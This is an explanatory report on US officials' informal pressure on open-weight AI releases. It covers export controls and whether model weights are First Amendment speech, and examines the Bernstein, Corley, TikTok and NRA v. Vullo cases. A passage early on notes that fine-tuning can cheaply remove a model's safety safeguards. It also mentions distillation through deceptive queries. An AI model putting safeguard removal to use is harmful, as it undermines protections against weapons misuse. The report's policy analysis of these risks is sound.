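# Informal US government pressure on open-weight AI releases and its constitutional limits

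## Open weights, and why Washington would rely on informal pressure

No US federal law requires the developer of an AI model to get permission before publishing it. Officials who want a particular model held back must use other means, such as asking the developer, extracting a promise, writing a term into a contract, attaching a condition to research money or computing time, or pressuring the website that would host the files. Lawyers use the word "jawboning" for officials' use of persuasion or pressure, instead of formal legal power, to change what private parties say or publish. The First Amendment limits how much pressure officials may apply. Most of the pressure on record from 2026 fell on models that companies sell as a service and never offered for download, so much of what can be said about open releases is inferred from related cases.

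### What publication gives away

A model's weights are numbers that an algorithm adjusts during training, using large quantities of data, to improve the model's outputs. Without trained weights, a model produces meaningless output, according to the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), a rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export-control office. A model's design and the code around it are often public or open to reverse engineering, but producing an advanced model's weights takes thousands of specialised chips several months, so the weights can be what a company guards most closely.

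The developer of a closed model keeps the weights, and everyone else uses the model through the developer's service. Anyone may download the weights of an open-weight model, whether or not the code and training data are also public. The term is narrower than "open source". Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) note in *Beyond the Binary*, a report from the Centre for Future Generations in Brussels, that many "open" releases leave out the training data or the full code, so outsiders could not rebuild the model from scratch. This omission matters little for risk, since the weights are enough to run and change the model.

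The changes worry officials. Developers of advanced models build in safeguards, such as training the model to refuse help with a chemical weapon. In a closed model, those safeguards apply to every request. Someone who holds the weights can cheaply weaken or remove them by fine-tuning the model, which means training it a little further on new data. Özcan and colleagues add that well-meaning users sometimes do this by accident, and that standard tests often miss the damage. Licence terms offer weak protection. Meta's licence for its open-weight models prohibited military use, but Chinese users allegedly used the models for military purposes.

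A developer also cannot take back a release, because people copy the files and pass them on, and the developer cannot reach the copies. Özcan and colleagues write that open weights "come with no undo button". By contrast, Anthropic was able to withdraw two closed models in June 2026. According to Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed an export licence before any foreign person could use the models. Anthropic could not check each user's nationality, so it switched both off for all customers worldwide. If it had published the weights a day earlier, it could have shut down its own service but not any copies that people had already downloaded.

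So officials who want to influence an open release have to do it before the upload, whereas with a closed model they can still ask for changes afterward. This is hard because they have to know that the release is coming, assess the model's dangers while only the developer can test it, and persuade a company that may have already announced a date.

### Why some want releases stopped and others want more

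The case for stopping certain releases rests on both this permanence and what the models can do. The Bureau of Industry and Security warned in January 2025 that advanced models could help non-experts make chemical or biological weapons and could support powerful cyberattacks. It added that a terrorist group with the weights might gain "permanent access to the full range of capabilities". The bureau was concerned with closed weights being stolen or diverted, but the same reasoning applies to weights that a developer gives away. At the time, however, the bureau judged the balance of risks and benefits differently for open models.

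Few people who make this case want to end open publication. Özcan and colleagues propose tiers, with more openness for models whose developers have shown them to be safe. They concede that nobody has yet seen widespread catastrophic misuse of open weights, but argue that waiting to learn from it would be too harmful. An essay in Tech Policy Press calls a ban on open models "a terrible idea" but says developers should have to reduce foreseeable risks to an acceptable level before release. Either approach would target a small number of unusually capable models.

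Some people see China as a further reason for informal pressure. Weights published in one country are available in every other country within hours, so if Washington alone held its developers back, anyone who wanted a dangerous capability could wait for a Chinese release. Restraint looks more useful if both governments agree to keep models above a certain level of danger unpublished. An American president could offer such an agreement only with some way to get American companies to comply, and without a statute that way would have to be informal. This argument concerns what an agreement would require, and as of mid-2025 Özcan and colleagues found no international consensus on open weights.

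American officials' public complaints about Chinese open models in July 2026 concerned the alleged copying of American models. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused the Chinese developer Moonshot of distillation, which means sending a rival's model masses of unauthorised or deceptive queries to copy its abilities. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent warned within hours that "open source is not open season on American IP" and raised the possibility of sanctions and export restrictions on the firms responsible. Those are formal powers aimed at foreign companies, and threatening to use them over alleged theft does not show that Washington wanted American developers to stop publishing open models.

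Many people want American developers to release more open-weight models. Open weights let small research groups study safety and build defences. They also let small firms make products that large laboratories would not bother with, such as translation software, an example given by the Bureau of Industry and Security. Most governments, universities and start-ups will never train a frontier model and will build on whatever they can download. For that reason, an essay in Just Security argues that shutting down American open-weight work would probably fail to slow China and would steer the rest of the world towards Chinese models. The Trump administration has leaned towards openness. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026), in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*, reported in August that its plan for voluntary government testing of advanced models before release exempts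 open ones.

Much of this disagreement depends on whether comparable models are already available. If a Chinese model of similar strength is on the internet, withholding an American one gives up influence and adds almost no safety. If the American model is well ahead of everything published, delaying its release also delays public access to that level of capability, though perhaps not for long. In 2024, the research group Epoch AI estimated that open models lagged the best closed ones by roughly 5 to 22 months, depending on the task. The effect of withholding a model may differ from one model to the next, so informal pressure appeals to officials partly because they can apply it to a single release without restricting others.

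### The gap in formal power

Export control is the closest the government comes to a formal power over publication. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department restrict exports of "dual-use" goods, software and technology, meaning those with both civilian and military uses. Cremean (2025) explains in *AI Export Controls* that the department keeps a list of controlled items and uses catch-all rules to restrict unlisted items based on who will receive them and for what use. Congress drafted the act broadly, but Cremean found that existing controls on AI software were narrow and covered only closed-weight AI.

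Under eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published*, unclassified software or technology is not subject to the export rules once someone has made it available to the public without restrictions on its further dissemination, for example by posting it on a public internet site. A developer may therefore need a licence to send weights privately to a partner abroad, but does not need one to post the same weights online for anyone to download, including Chinese military laboratories.

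This exclusion sits in a regulation that the Commerce Department can amend, and it already has two exceptions, which keep controls on certain published encryption software and on computer files ready for use in a machine that makes guns. The department could add a third for the weights of very capable models, but it would then have to defend it. Under the 2018 act, by Cremean's account, regulators must weigh whether foreigners are developing the same technology, how a control would affect domestic development, and whether it would actually limit the technology's spread. The case for controlling open models is weak on at least the first and last of these. A second Just Security article adds that export controls would oblige developers to check the identity of each person who downloads a model, which would destroy open access, and would do little about misuse inside the United States. Requiring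 a licence for publication would also raise First Amendment problems.

The government came closest to controlling weights in January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration. The AI Diffusion Rule, as the bureau's *Framework* is known, required a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ computational operations, a threshold meant to cover the generation of models then arriving. The bureau would presumptively deny licences for most destinations, but companies from a list of close partners could qualify for an exception. The rule did not apply to published weights. The bureau knew of no open model above the threshold, thought the best open models were weaker than the best closed ones, and concluded that the benefits of unlicensed publication "currently outweigh the risks". It qualified its reasoning with "for now" and "today", which left room to change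 its position later.

Open releases would even have loosened the control on closed models. The rule exempted any closed model less capable than the strongest open-weight model, since there would be little reason to steal a model when a better one could be downloaded. Each stronger open release, from any country, would therefore have raised the capability threshold at which closed models were controlled.

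Companies never had to comply with the rule, because on 13 May 2025, two days before the main compliance date, the Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce it and planned to rescind it. GAO, Congress's audit agency, found in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a decision of 12 May 2026, that the rule was still legally in effect despite the announcement. On 19 November 2026, a new rule on chips and data centres removed most of the old one, including the entry for model weights, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026). That entry was the only control Washington had written for the weights of frontier models, and it never covered open weights.

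### The informal levers

An informal lever is a way for the government to influence a release without a law, rule or order forbidding it. Each lever works through something the developer wants or fears from the government.

| Lever | What the government gives or threatens | Developers who depend on it |
|---|---|---|
| Request | Goodwill and shared intelligence; the unspoken chance of trouble elsewhere | Large US companies with other business before the government |
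| Voluntary commitment | Public credit and a say in how testing works; embarrassment for a company that breaks its word | Companies that sell themselves as responsible |
| Contract term | Federal sales, or their loss | Suppliers to federal agencies, above all the military |
| Grant or computing condition | Research money, or time on government computers | Universities, non-profit laboratories, some start-ups |
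| Pressure on a host | Goodwill or trouble for the website; for the developer, the loss of its main channel | Developers who publish through someone else's site, foreign ones included |

Which levers could work on a developer depends mostly on how it funds its work, though none has a record of success with open weights. A company that sells to the Pentagon and needs federal permits has many reasons to agree to an official's informal request. A small group with private funding and its own website has hardly any. Chinese developers, who publish many of the strongest open models, are beyond the reach of every lever in the table except the last, and they could get around that one. If Hugging Face, the main repository for open models, refused a file, the developer could post it on a server abroad.

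Events in 2026 show how hard it can be to tell a request from an order, though again with closed models. CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) reported that the administration had asked OpenAI to limit access to its model GPT-5.6, but a White House official told the network that the White House does not approve private companies' releases. Submitting a model for the government's pre-release tests is likewise voluntary, yet some in the industry thought it risky to release a model without them, according to *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), a summary of American press reports by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua. The summary also included a warning for open developers that models exempt at first might face review later if their abilities jumped.

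### What the First Amendment adds

The First Amendment bars the government, but not private companies, from abridging the freedom of speech or of the press, so a developer that decides for itself to keep its weights closed raises no constitutional question. Courts are most suspicious of a prior restraint, a government bar on speech before its publication, and presume it unconstitutional. If weights are speech, a rule requiring developers to get a licence before posting them would invite a challenge as a prior restraint. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers it unclear whether weights are speech, but would build First Amendment protections into any licensing scheme regardless.

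Informal pressure raises a different problem, because officials may speak too. A cabinet secretary can call a planned release reckless, publish the evidence and urge the company to wait. Under the test the Supreme Court applied in *NRA v. Vullo* in 2024, this becomes coercion if the secretary's words could reasonably be understood as a threat of adverse government action made to punish or suppress speech. Adding that the company's pending export licences may depend on its answer could turn the same request into such a threat. The government may also choose what to buy and what research to fund, but it may not always require a recipient to give up a constitutional right in exchange for a benefit. Courts call a requirement that crosses this line an unconstitutional condition.

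## Whether publishing model weights is protected speech

A developer can use the First Amendment's limits on official pressure to stop interference with a release only if publishing weights is speech. If publishing weights is more like shipping an engine part, an official's threat to stop it does not suppress speech, and the developer would have to object on other grounds, such as the official's lack of legal authority. In either case, the official may not punish the developer for criticising the government.

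As of September 2025, the Supreme Court had never decided whether software is speech, according to *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025). There is no known ruling from 2025 or 2026 on whether model weights are speech, although a trial court could have touched on the question without attracting notice. Anthropic's 2026 dispute with the Pentagon is unlikely to settle it. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group that filed a brief in the case, says the government retaliated against the company for publicly refusing to allow certain military uses of its models, and a court can decide that claim without ruling on weights. Lawyers therefore argue mostly from three cases about computer code that appeals courts decided between 1999 and 2001.

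### The encryption cases

As a doctoral student at Berkeley, Daniel Bernstein devised an encryption method called Snuffle. He described it in an academic paper and in source code, the text of a program as programmers write it, and later added instructions in English. The State Department told him that Snuffle was a munition and that he needed a licence to "export" any of the three. He sued in February 1995. During the case, the Commerce Department took over the export rules for encryption, which treated posting code on the internet as an export if foreigners could reach it but required no licence for the same code printed on paper.

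In *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, ruled two to one for Bernstein. The majority first considered whether source code is expression. A computer cannot run source code until another program translates it into object code, the ones and zeros that a processor executes. Programmers therefore write source code partly for other people, and cryptographers use it to express ideas precisely, much as mathematicians use equations. The government argued that source code also controls machines, but the majority answered that expression does not lose its protection because it has a function.

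The judges then held that the licensing scheme was an unconstitutional prior restraint because it gave officials too much discretion with too few safeguards. Officials could refuse a licence whenever they thought an export inconsistent with national security or foreign policy. They had no deadline once they referred an application to the President, and no court could review a refusal. The judges also cited evidence of self-censorship from software vendors, who had said they had good reason to keep complaints about the process quiet because they depended on the regulators. Developers who need permits or contracts today could have the same reason to stay quiet.

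*Bernstein* offers less support for treating weights as protected speech than its reputation suggests. The majority wrote that much software is surely not expressive, and in a footnote it expressed no opinion on object code. Judge Thomas Nelson argued in dissent that exporting encryption code is conduct, because most people who obtain the code want to use it rather than read it. That argument fits weights better than it fits Bernstein's program, Snuffle, because downloaded weights work as soon as someone loads them into standard software, while the code Bernstein submitted lacked a component and could not encrypt anything.

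The victory lasted less than five months. On 30 September, in *Bernstein v. U.S. Dept. of Justice* (1999), the Ninth Circuit agreed to rehear the case before a larger panel and withdrew the opinion. The government loosened the rules before the rehearing, and the case went back to the trial court. In October 2002, a Justice Department lawyer told the judge that the government would not enforce several parts of the new rules, according to Bernstein's *Crypto Case on Indefinite Hold* (2003). The judge relied on those promises and dismissed the case without deciding whether the rules were constitutional. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's case history, *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*, gives the ground for dismissal as lack of standing. To have standing, a plaintiff must show an injury that the defendant caused and a court can remedy. The 1999 opinion has no legal force, though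 other courts have often cited it, as Rozenshtein points out in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* (2024).

A law blogger complained in *The Bernstein Cryptography Case Is Dismissed* (2003) that the government had eased its rules whenever a court looked likely to strike them down, and had promised not to prosecute people whom the rules still covered. An agency that pressured a developer over model weights might similarly avoid a ruling by dropping its demand once the developer sued.

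Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, brought a similar challenge. He wanted to post encryption programs on his website to show students how computers work. In 1997 the Commerce Department told him that its controls covered four of the five programs he had submitted. It also said he could export a chapter of his textbook in print but might need a licence to export it electronically. A trial judge sided with the government.

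The Sixth Circuit reversed that decision in *Junger v. Daley* (2000). The judges held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas about programming. They wrote that what the code does matters later, when a court weighs the government's reasons for restricting it. They accepted that national security could outweigh the interest in free exchange, but found that the record did not show whether it did. They sent the case back for the trial judge to consider the newly loosened rules. *Junger* is binding on federal courts in four states, but it concerns source code, and the appeals court never decided whether the licensing rules were constitutional.

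### What code expresses and what it does

*Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001) concerned DeCSS, a program that people ran to remove the encryption from DVDs. Film studios had encrypted the discs so that only licensed players could show them. Eric Corley, who published a magazine for hackers, posted DeCSS, and the studios sued him under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which bans trafficking in such tools. A trial judge ordered Corley to stop posting the program and to stop knowingly linking to sites that carried it.

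The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York, agreed that code can be speech, because a programmer who reads it learns something. It then distinguished the information DeCSS gave a reader from what the program did on a computer. A user can run a program with one click and without understanding it, whereas a recipe produces nothing until a cook understands it and acts on it. The judges compared DeCSS to a skeleton key and reasoned that the government may ban keys that open jail cells even if some have a slogan stamped on them. Because the law restricted DeCSS for what it unlocked, they applied the more lenient of the two tests explained below and upheld the order. They gave heavy weight to the speed of copying, because anyone in the world could pass the program on once it was online. Corley had suggested no way to stop that while leaving the code available to read.

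*Corley* is probably the most important of the three cases for weights. Even if a developer persuades a court that weights are partly speech, the government can answer that it is restricting only what the weights do. The point about copying also applies fully, since a developer cannot recall published weights. But in *Corley*, Congress had written the ban and a judge had issued the order after a trial. An official who decides model by model which weights may go online has the kind of discretion that troubled the judges in *Bernstein*.

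The Second Circuit also considered who receives the communication. A year earlier it had denied protection to a program that generated buy and sell signals for currency traders, because the sellers had told customers to follow the signals mechanically. In *Corley* the court explained that code can be protected when one programmer uses it to inform another, but never when it is addressed to a computer. Much of the argument about weights is over whether anyone receives them as information.

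### The argument that weights are speech

Researchers download weights to study how a model works, test its safeguards and compare it with other models, and a developer who publishes them is sharing the result of an experiment. In 2024 the Center for Democracy and Technology and Mozilla led a comment to a Commerce Department agency that was studying open models. Rozenshtein reports that they warned that courts might find that export controls on publishing weights "unconstitutionally hinder scientific dialogue", and that they cited the source-code cases. The Abundance Institute's *Public Interest Comment* (2024), sent to the same agency, likewise argues that the First Amendment constrains the government's ability to limit the publication and use of open models.

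Another argument is that even a language model's function is expressive, because it writes text, whereas DeCSS decrypted DVDs. In *Freedom of Speech and AI Output*, Volokh, Lemley and Henderson (2023) argue that the First Amendment protects technologies that make it easier to speak, including the printing press, the internet and AI programs. They compare AI programs to cameras and voice recorders, which courts protect because people use them to gather material for their own speech. They were writing about outputs, but the comparison can extend to weights. If the government cannot keep cameras from people who want to film the police, perhaps it also cannot keep a writing tool from people who want to run it on their own computers.

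A third group of writers focuses on the developer's choices. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court treated a social media company's decisions about which posts to show as a form of editing, which the First Amendment protects. Barthold (2026), in *AI + 1A*, published by the think tank TechFreedom, argues that AI companies make comparable choices when they select training data, set a model's objectives and design its guardrails. Paradis (2024) also starts from *Moody* and concludes that lawmakers' focus on AI models raises urgent First Amendment questions, at least for language models. Barthold's argument concerns outputs. To apply it to weights, a developer would have to argue that the weights record those editorial choices, much as a printing plate records a newspaper's. That would be harder for a model trained on nearly everything its developer could collect.

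EFF made the broadest claim, in response to the June 2026 export order on Anthropic's closed models. It argued that restricting access to AI models raises the same constitutional concerns as the old restrictions on encryption, especially when officials act without clear and fair standards. It also accepted that real cybersecurity risks might justify limited regulation.

### The argument that weights are a machine part

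Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, thinks the source-code cases point the other way. Anyone who knows a little of the programming language Python can follow the code for a small model, but even a skilled engineer sees that model's weights as a list of numbers, and a full-size model has billions of them. People share weights so that a computer can run the model, and seldom to convey an idea. He accepts that there is no clean line between speech and function, but considers weights much closer to function than to speech. He also rejects "code is speech" as a summary of *Bernstein*, which he reads as showing only that something can be both code and speech.

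On this view, weights are not speech merely because people can learn from them, since people can learn from any object. Rozenshtein borrows an example from Orin Kerr, a legal scholar who criticised *Junger*. The best way to explain a new padlock may be to let someone take it apart, but that does not make the padlock speech. Rozenshtein gives a similar answer to the claim that weights are scientific data. Weights may be a compressed version of the training data, but people mainly use them to run a model.

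Mark and Scher, who work at AI safety organisations and favour government approval of releases, think the First Amendment probably protects training and inference algorithms, the procedures for building and running a model. Engineers write these procedures as text and discuss them with each other. Mark and Scher think weights are probably unprotected, like object code, because nobody discusses trillions of parameters one at a time. They write that the judges in *Bernstein* denied protection to object code, but the judges left that question open, so the case does not establish the comparison, which may still be right.

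Others have reached the same conclusion. *Securing the Weights* (Trevino and Nikolich, 2026) calls weights predominantly functional and treats sharing them as conduct. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* calls the First Amendment case against a California AI safety bill, including the objection about distributing weights, "quite weak", though its contributors disagreed about whether the bill was good policy. Rozenshtein generally supports open models, so his legal view, unlike many people's on this subject, does not match his policy preference.

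The sceptics are right that people cannot read weights, but Rozenshtein's own exceptions show why that may not decide the matter. He notes that the government could not ban the sale of a video game, even though nobody reads the object code on the disc. By the same reasoning, a limit on sharing weights might violate users' rights if it stopped them from using the model. He thinks this will seldom matter because most people use closed models or reach a model through the cloud. But blocking the weights would cut off people who use models whose developers offer no service of their own, and researchers who need to change a model directly.

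His other exception is for a developer who publishes weights as a protest, for instance against AI regulation. The First Amendment would apply, but the government could still win if it had an important reason unrelated to the message and restricted no more speech than it needed to.

A court that followed the existing cases closely would probably not treat weights as speech in themselves, but it might still protect the people who want to use them. A developer under pressure would then be less certain of protection, because it would have to rely partly on its users' rights.

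### Weights, outputs and research papers

An open release usually includes several things, and the First Amendment may treat each one differently. A research paper has the strongest claim to protection. Even in Bernstein's case, the State Department eventually said its rules did not restrict his paper. Mark and Scher think a scheme to classify AI research and block its publication would be a classic prior restraint. The government would have to show that publication would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage", a standard from the Supreme Court's 1971 Pentagon Papers decision. In 1979 a trial judge did block a magazine, *The Progressive*, from printing an article about how a hydrogen bomb works. The government dropped the case after a newspaper published similar material, so no higher court reviewed the order.

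Source code for training or running a model has the next-strongest claim to protection, supported by *Junger*. The status of a model's outputs is more contested. Volokh and colleagues' strongest argument rests on the rights of readers. They argue that the Supreme Court has protected Americans' right to receive foreign propaganda, regardless of its authors' rights, and that a reader can gain as much from a chatbot. Atkinson, Hwang and Morrison (2025) reply in *Intentionally Unintentional* that models have no intentions, so their outputs are not speech and users have no right to receive them. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Of Slop and Swarms* observes that it is still unsettled when the First Amendment protects machine-generated material that lacks any meaningful human contribution.

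A ruling that model outputs are protected speech would not settle whether weights are. Trevino and Nikolich accept that listeners may have rights in what a model produces, but deny that those rights extend to the parameters that produce it. This distinction affects what an official can safely ask for. Pressing a developer to cut a method from its paper interferes with speech that courts clearly protect, but the developer has a much weaker claim if it is pressed to publish the paper and withhold the weights.

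### How a court would test a delay

Judges usually apply one of two tests to a law that restricts speech, and the Supreme Court describes both in *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* (2025). A content-based law, which restricts speech because of its subject or message, faces strict scrutiny, so the government must prove that the law is "narrowly tailored to serve compelling state interests". A content-neutral law faces intermediate scrutiny, so it must advance an important interest unrelated to suppressing speech, without burdening substantially more speech than necessary. The government often wins under intermediate scrutiny and seldom under strict scrutiny. If the restricted activity is not speech, judges require little more than a rational reason for the law.

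The *TikTok* case concerned a 2024 law that barred American companies from distributing or updating the app unless its Chinese parent company, ByteDance, gave up control. The justices assumed, without deciding, that the First Amendment applied. They treated the law as content-neutral because the government wanted to stop China from collecting data on 170 million American users, regardless of what those users posted. They upheld it under intermediate scrutiny. SCOTUSblog's *TikTok, Inc. v. Garland* lists the vote as 9–0. The appeals court had assumed that strict scrutiny applied and still upheld the law.

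Suppose Congress required developers to wait 90 days before publishing the weights of any AI model that, in a government test, broke into well-defended networks without human help. Software companies would use the time to find and fix the flaws that the model could exploit. A court would almost certainly uphold the rule if it did not consider weights to be speech, but otherwise it would have to decide which First Amendment test to apply.

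The government would call the rule content-neutral because it applies to what a model can do to a network, whatever opinions the model expresses. *Corley* supports treating such functions separately from speech. The developer could cite *TikTok*, where the justices treated the law as content-neutral partly because TikTok could not escape it by changing its speech. A developer, by contrast, could escape the 90-day rule by training the hacking ability out of the model. The justices also noted that a law can be content-based if it regulates speech because of its function or purpose. Mark and Scher add that safety tests of language models mostly examine text, so a court might see a rule based on them as a restriction on what models may write.

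The rule would have a good chance of surviving intermediate scrutiny. Protecting computer networks is an important interest, but the judges in *Junger* noted that the government must also show that the harm is real and that the restriction will reduce it "in a direct and material way". Test results would help show that the harm is real. It would be hard to show that the rule reduces the harm if people could already download a comparable model. The burden on speech would be modest, since the developer could publish its paper and code at once and the weights three months later, whereas Corley lost the right to post his program at all.

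Strict scrutiny would be much harder to pass. National security can be a compelling interest, and the government does not always have to prove that an attack is near. Mark and Scher point to *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), in which the Supreme Court let the government stop a group from teaching law and peaceful dispute resolution to designated terrorist organisations. The government would have more trouble showing that the rule was narrowly tailored. The developer would argue that the rule covers too little, because foreign weights stay online and closed models with the same abilities stay on sale. It would also argue that the rule covers too much, because defenders need the model too, and that the government could instead ask for early access on their behalf. The government would reply that a closed model keeps its safeguards and can be switched off by its developer. It might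 win if the rule set a short delay and a high threshold, but a rule that covered many models or lasted for a year would probably fail.

The wording of the rule would matter under either test. A fixed wait that starts when a model crosses a published threshold leaves officials little to decide. If the developer instead had to wait until the Commerce Department was satisfied, the rule would look much more like the scheme in *Bernstein*, where the judges said their concern about licensing applied even to content-neutral rules. To be safe, Congress would have to include clear criteria, a deadline and quick court review. Mark and Scher think a licensing scheme with these safeguards could survive, and that a content-neutral rule about the time, place or manner of speech might not need them.

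*TikTok* offers the government less support than the result suggests. The justices stressed that their holding was narrow and rested on a foreign adversary's control of the app, a factor that is absent when the developer is American. They also noted that foreign organisations operating abroad have no First Amendment rights. A Chinese laboratory that posts weights from China therefore could not challenge American restrictions under the First Amendment, but an American website that hosts the files, or an American who wants to download them, might be able to.

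The justices were also reviewing an act of Congress. Their closing passage, reproduced in Ballotpedia's *TikTok, Inc. v. Garland*, relied on Congress's determination that a sale was necessary to address "well-supported national security concerns". An official who phones a developer to ask for a delay has no such determination to cite. A judge may also have no written rule to consult on how long the delay was meant to last or which models it covered.

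## NRA v. Vullo: when persuasion becomes coercion

The Supreme Court's two main rulings on when official pressure becomes unlawful concern paperback books and insurance for gun owners. Neither involved software, so applying them to model weights is an inference.

### The Rhode Island book lists

In 1956 Rhode Island's legislature set up a commission to combat juvenile delinquency. Its members voted on which books and magazines were unsuitable for minors, then sent booksellers and distributors notices listing 106 titles. The University of Chicago law professor Genevieve Lakier writes in *Enforcing the First Amendment in an Era of Jawboning* (2026) that the commission thanked recipients for their "cooperation", told them the local police chief had the same list, and warned that the attorney general would act if anyone failed to comply. Police officers sometimes visited a few days later to ask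 what the recipient had done. Recipients almost always withdrew the titles.

The commission had no power to ban a book or prosecute anyone. When publishers sued, Rhode Island's highest court ruled that the booksellers had been free to ignore the notices. The US Supreme Court disagreed in *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963). It reasoned that people do not lightly ignore "thinly veiled threats" of prosecution, and that these notices read like orders and had stopped the books from circulating. The Court called this a system of informal censorship. It amounted to a prior restraint without the prompt court supervision that a lawful one requires.

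The justices did not ask whether any of the listed books were legally obscene, although the state could have banned those that were. They also allowed police to consult a distributor in private if the purpose is genuinely to help it obey a valid law and avoid prosecution.

Booksellers gave in easily because they sold many titles and lost little by dropping one, while a prosecution could ruin their reputation. Lakier finds the same pattern in radio. In 1971 the Federal Communications Commission threatened the licences of stations that played songs promoting drugs, and its staff then circulated a list of 22 songs. Stations across the country stopped playing them. A website that hosts weights for thousands of developers would have similar reasons to remove a single model under government pressure.

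### What the NRA accused Vullo of doing

In *National Rifle Association of America v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court took its facts mostly from the complaint of the NRA, a gun-rights group, because at that stage of the case it had to assume the allegations were true. Maria Vullo ran New York's Department of Financial Services, which regulates the insurers and banks that do business in the state. She could open investigations, bring civil charges and refer suspected crimes to the attorney general.

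The NRA offered its members insurance policies that Lockton administered and Chubb and Lloyd's of London underwrote. One policy, Carry Guard, covered costs arising from the use of a licensed gun. It applied even if the owner had intentionally committed a crime, which New York law did not allow. Vullo began investigating in October 2017 after a tip that originated with a gun-control group. She also found that the NRA had promoted Carry Guard without the required licence. The NRA later conceded that the policies were illegal.

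After a gunman killed 17 people at a school in Parkland, Florida, on 14 February 2018, some companies publicly cut ties with the NRA. On 27 February, Vullo met senior Lloyd's executives in private. According to the NRA, she told them that she wanted to use her powers to make guns less available, including by weakening the NRA. She then raised technical violations in the group insurance market that were unrelated to the NRA. Other organisations, including the New York State Bar Association, offered similar policies. Vullo said her department would be less interested in these violations if Lloyd's stopped insuring gun groups. Lloyd's agreed to stop underwriting firearm policies and to scale back its NRA business. In return, Vullo would take action only against the syndicates (the groups of investors behind Lloyd's policies) that served the NRA.

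Vullo went public on 19 April with two nearly identical letters, one to insurers and one to other financial firms. The letters "encouraged" them to review relationships with the NRA or similar groups and to manage the "reputational risks". Her department monitored such risks, so the firms had reason to take the phrase seriously. In a press release with Governor Andrew Cuomo the same day, she urged every insurer and bank in the state to join those that had already dropped the NRA.

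Within three weeks, Lockton and Chubb had signed settlements with fines of $7 million and $1.3 million. Both promised not to offer NRA-endorsed insurance, even if it was lawful. Lloyd's announced on 9 May that it was cutting ties with the NRA, and agreed to a $5 million fine in December.

### The rule and the four factors

The Second Circuit ruled against the NRA in 2022. It considered the letters even-toned attempts at persuasion. It found the Lloyd's meeting a "closer call" but decided that Vullo was doing her job as a regulator.

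The Supreme Court ruled unanimously for the NRA in May 2024. Justice Sonia Sotomayor wrote that an official may forcefully condemn a view and try to persuade others to reject it, but may not use the power of the state to punish or suppress it. A plaintiff who says the government silenced it by coercing a third party must plausibly allege that the official's conduct, seen in context, "could be reasonably understood to convey a threat of adverse government action" and that its purpose was to punish or suppress the plaintiff's speech. Sotomayor added that officials may not coerce speakers directly either, so the rule would protect a developer whether an official threatens the developer itself or the company that hosts its model.

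Lower courts generally consider four factors when they decide whether an official made a threat:

- the official's wording and tone
- whether the official has regulatory authority over the recipient
- whether the recipient perceived a threat
- whether the official mentioned adverse consequences

The justices called these factors a useful but incomplete guide. Justice Neil Gorsuch warned in a concurrence against considering them one at a time, which he thought had contributed to the Second Circuit's mistake. The April letters look mild on their own, but less so alongside the account of the Lloyd's meeting.

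Vullo's authority counted against her, because people feel less free to ignore someone with direct power over them. The reaction at Lloyd's also counted against her, since board minutes there recorded that her investigation had turned guns into a regulatory and legal matter. She had offered leniency instead of threatening a penalty, but the justices held that either can be coercive. They quoted a brief in which the federal government argued that there is no constitutional difference between "comply or I'll prosecute" and "comply and I'll look the other way".

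Vullo also argued that the insurance was illegal and that selling insurance is not speech. The Court rejected both arguments because the NRA alleged that she was using her power over insurance to weaken its advocacy. An official who threatened a developer's cloud provider or bank over a release could expect similar arguments to fail.

The justices did not decide whether Vullo did what the NRA alleged or, if she did, whether she would have to pay damages. They also did not say how subtle a hint can be and still count as a threat.

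In her concurrence, Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson also raised the open question of how to treat coercion of a business that does not distribute the speech at issue. She thought the clearest cases were those in which officials coerce a distributor, such as a bookseller or a billboard company. Insurers do not distribute the NRA's speech, so she suggested treating much of the case as retaliation. The NRA would then probably have to show that hostility to its speech was a substantial motive, and Vullo could still win by proving that she would have done the same without that hostility. On Jackson's view, pressure on a website to remove a model would be a clearer case than *Vullo*, if weights are speech.

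### How the case ended

The case went back to the Second Circuit, which could reconsider whether Vullo had qualified immunity. This doctrine protects officials from damages unless they violated a right that was clearly established when they acted. The Second Circuit's *National Rifle Association of America v. Vullo* (2025), issued on 17 July, held that she had immunity. The judges accepted that the general ban on coercing private parties to suppress speech was well established, but found it unclear whether the ban covered "regulatory action directed at the nonexpressive conduct of third parties", in this case selling insurance. Mealey's' *2nd Circuit Reverses Ruling In Free Speech Suit Arising From Insurance Program* (2025) quotes them on the "markedly attenuated link" between such enforcement and any harm to the NRA's rights. The judges told the trial court to dismiss the remaining claims.

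The NRA asked the Supreme Court to review that ruling, arguing that an obvious violation is clearly established even if the facts differ somewhat from those of earlier cases. According to SCOTUSblog's *National Rifle Association of America v. Vullo*, the justices declined to hear the case on 23 February 2026. The trial court had dismissed the claims against Cuomo and the department in 2021, so the NRA received no damages despite its unanimous Supreme Court win in 2024. No jury ever decided what happened at the Lloyd's meeting, but the rule from the 2024 decision still binds every lower court.

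Officials who did the same today would have a weaker claim to immunity than Vullo, because courts judged her by the law as it stood in 2018. Since 2024, officials have had notice that a threat is not excused because it targets a speaker's business partners instead of the speaker. But an official who pressed a developer to withhold weights could still argue that no court had clearly established that weights are speech. Immunity would not prevent a judge from ordering the official to stop, if the developer had standing to seek that order.

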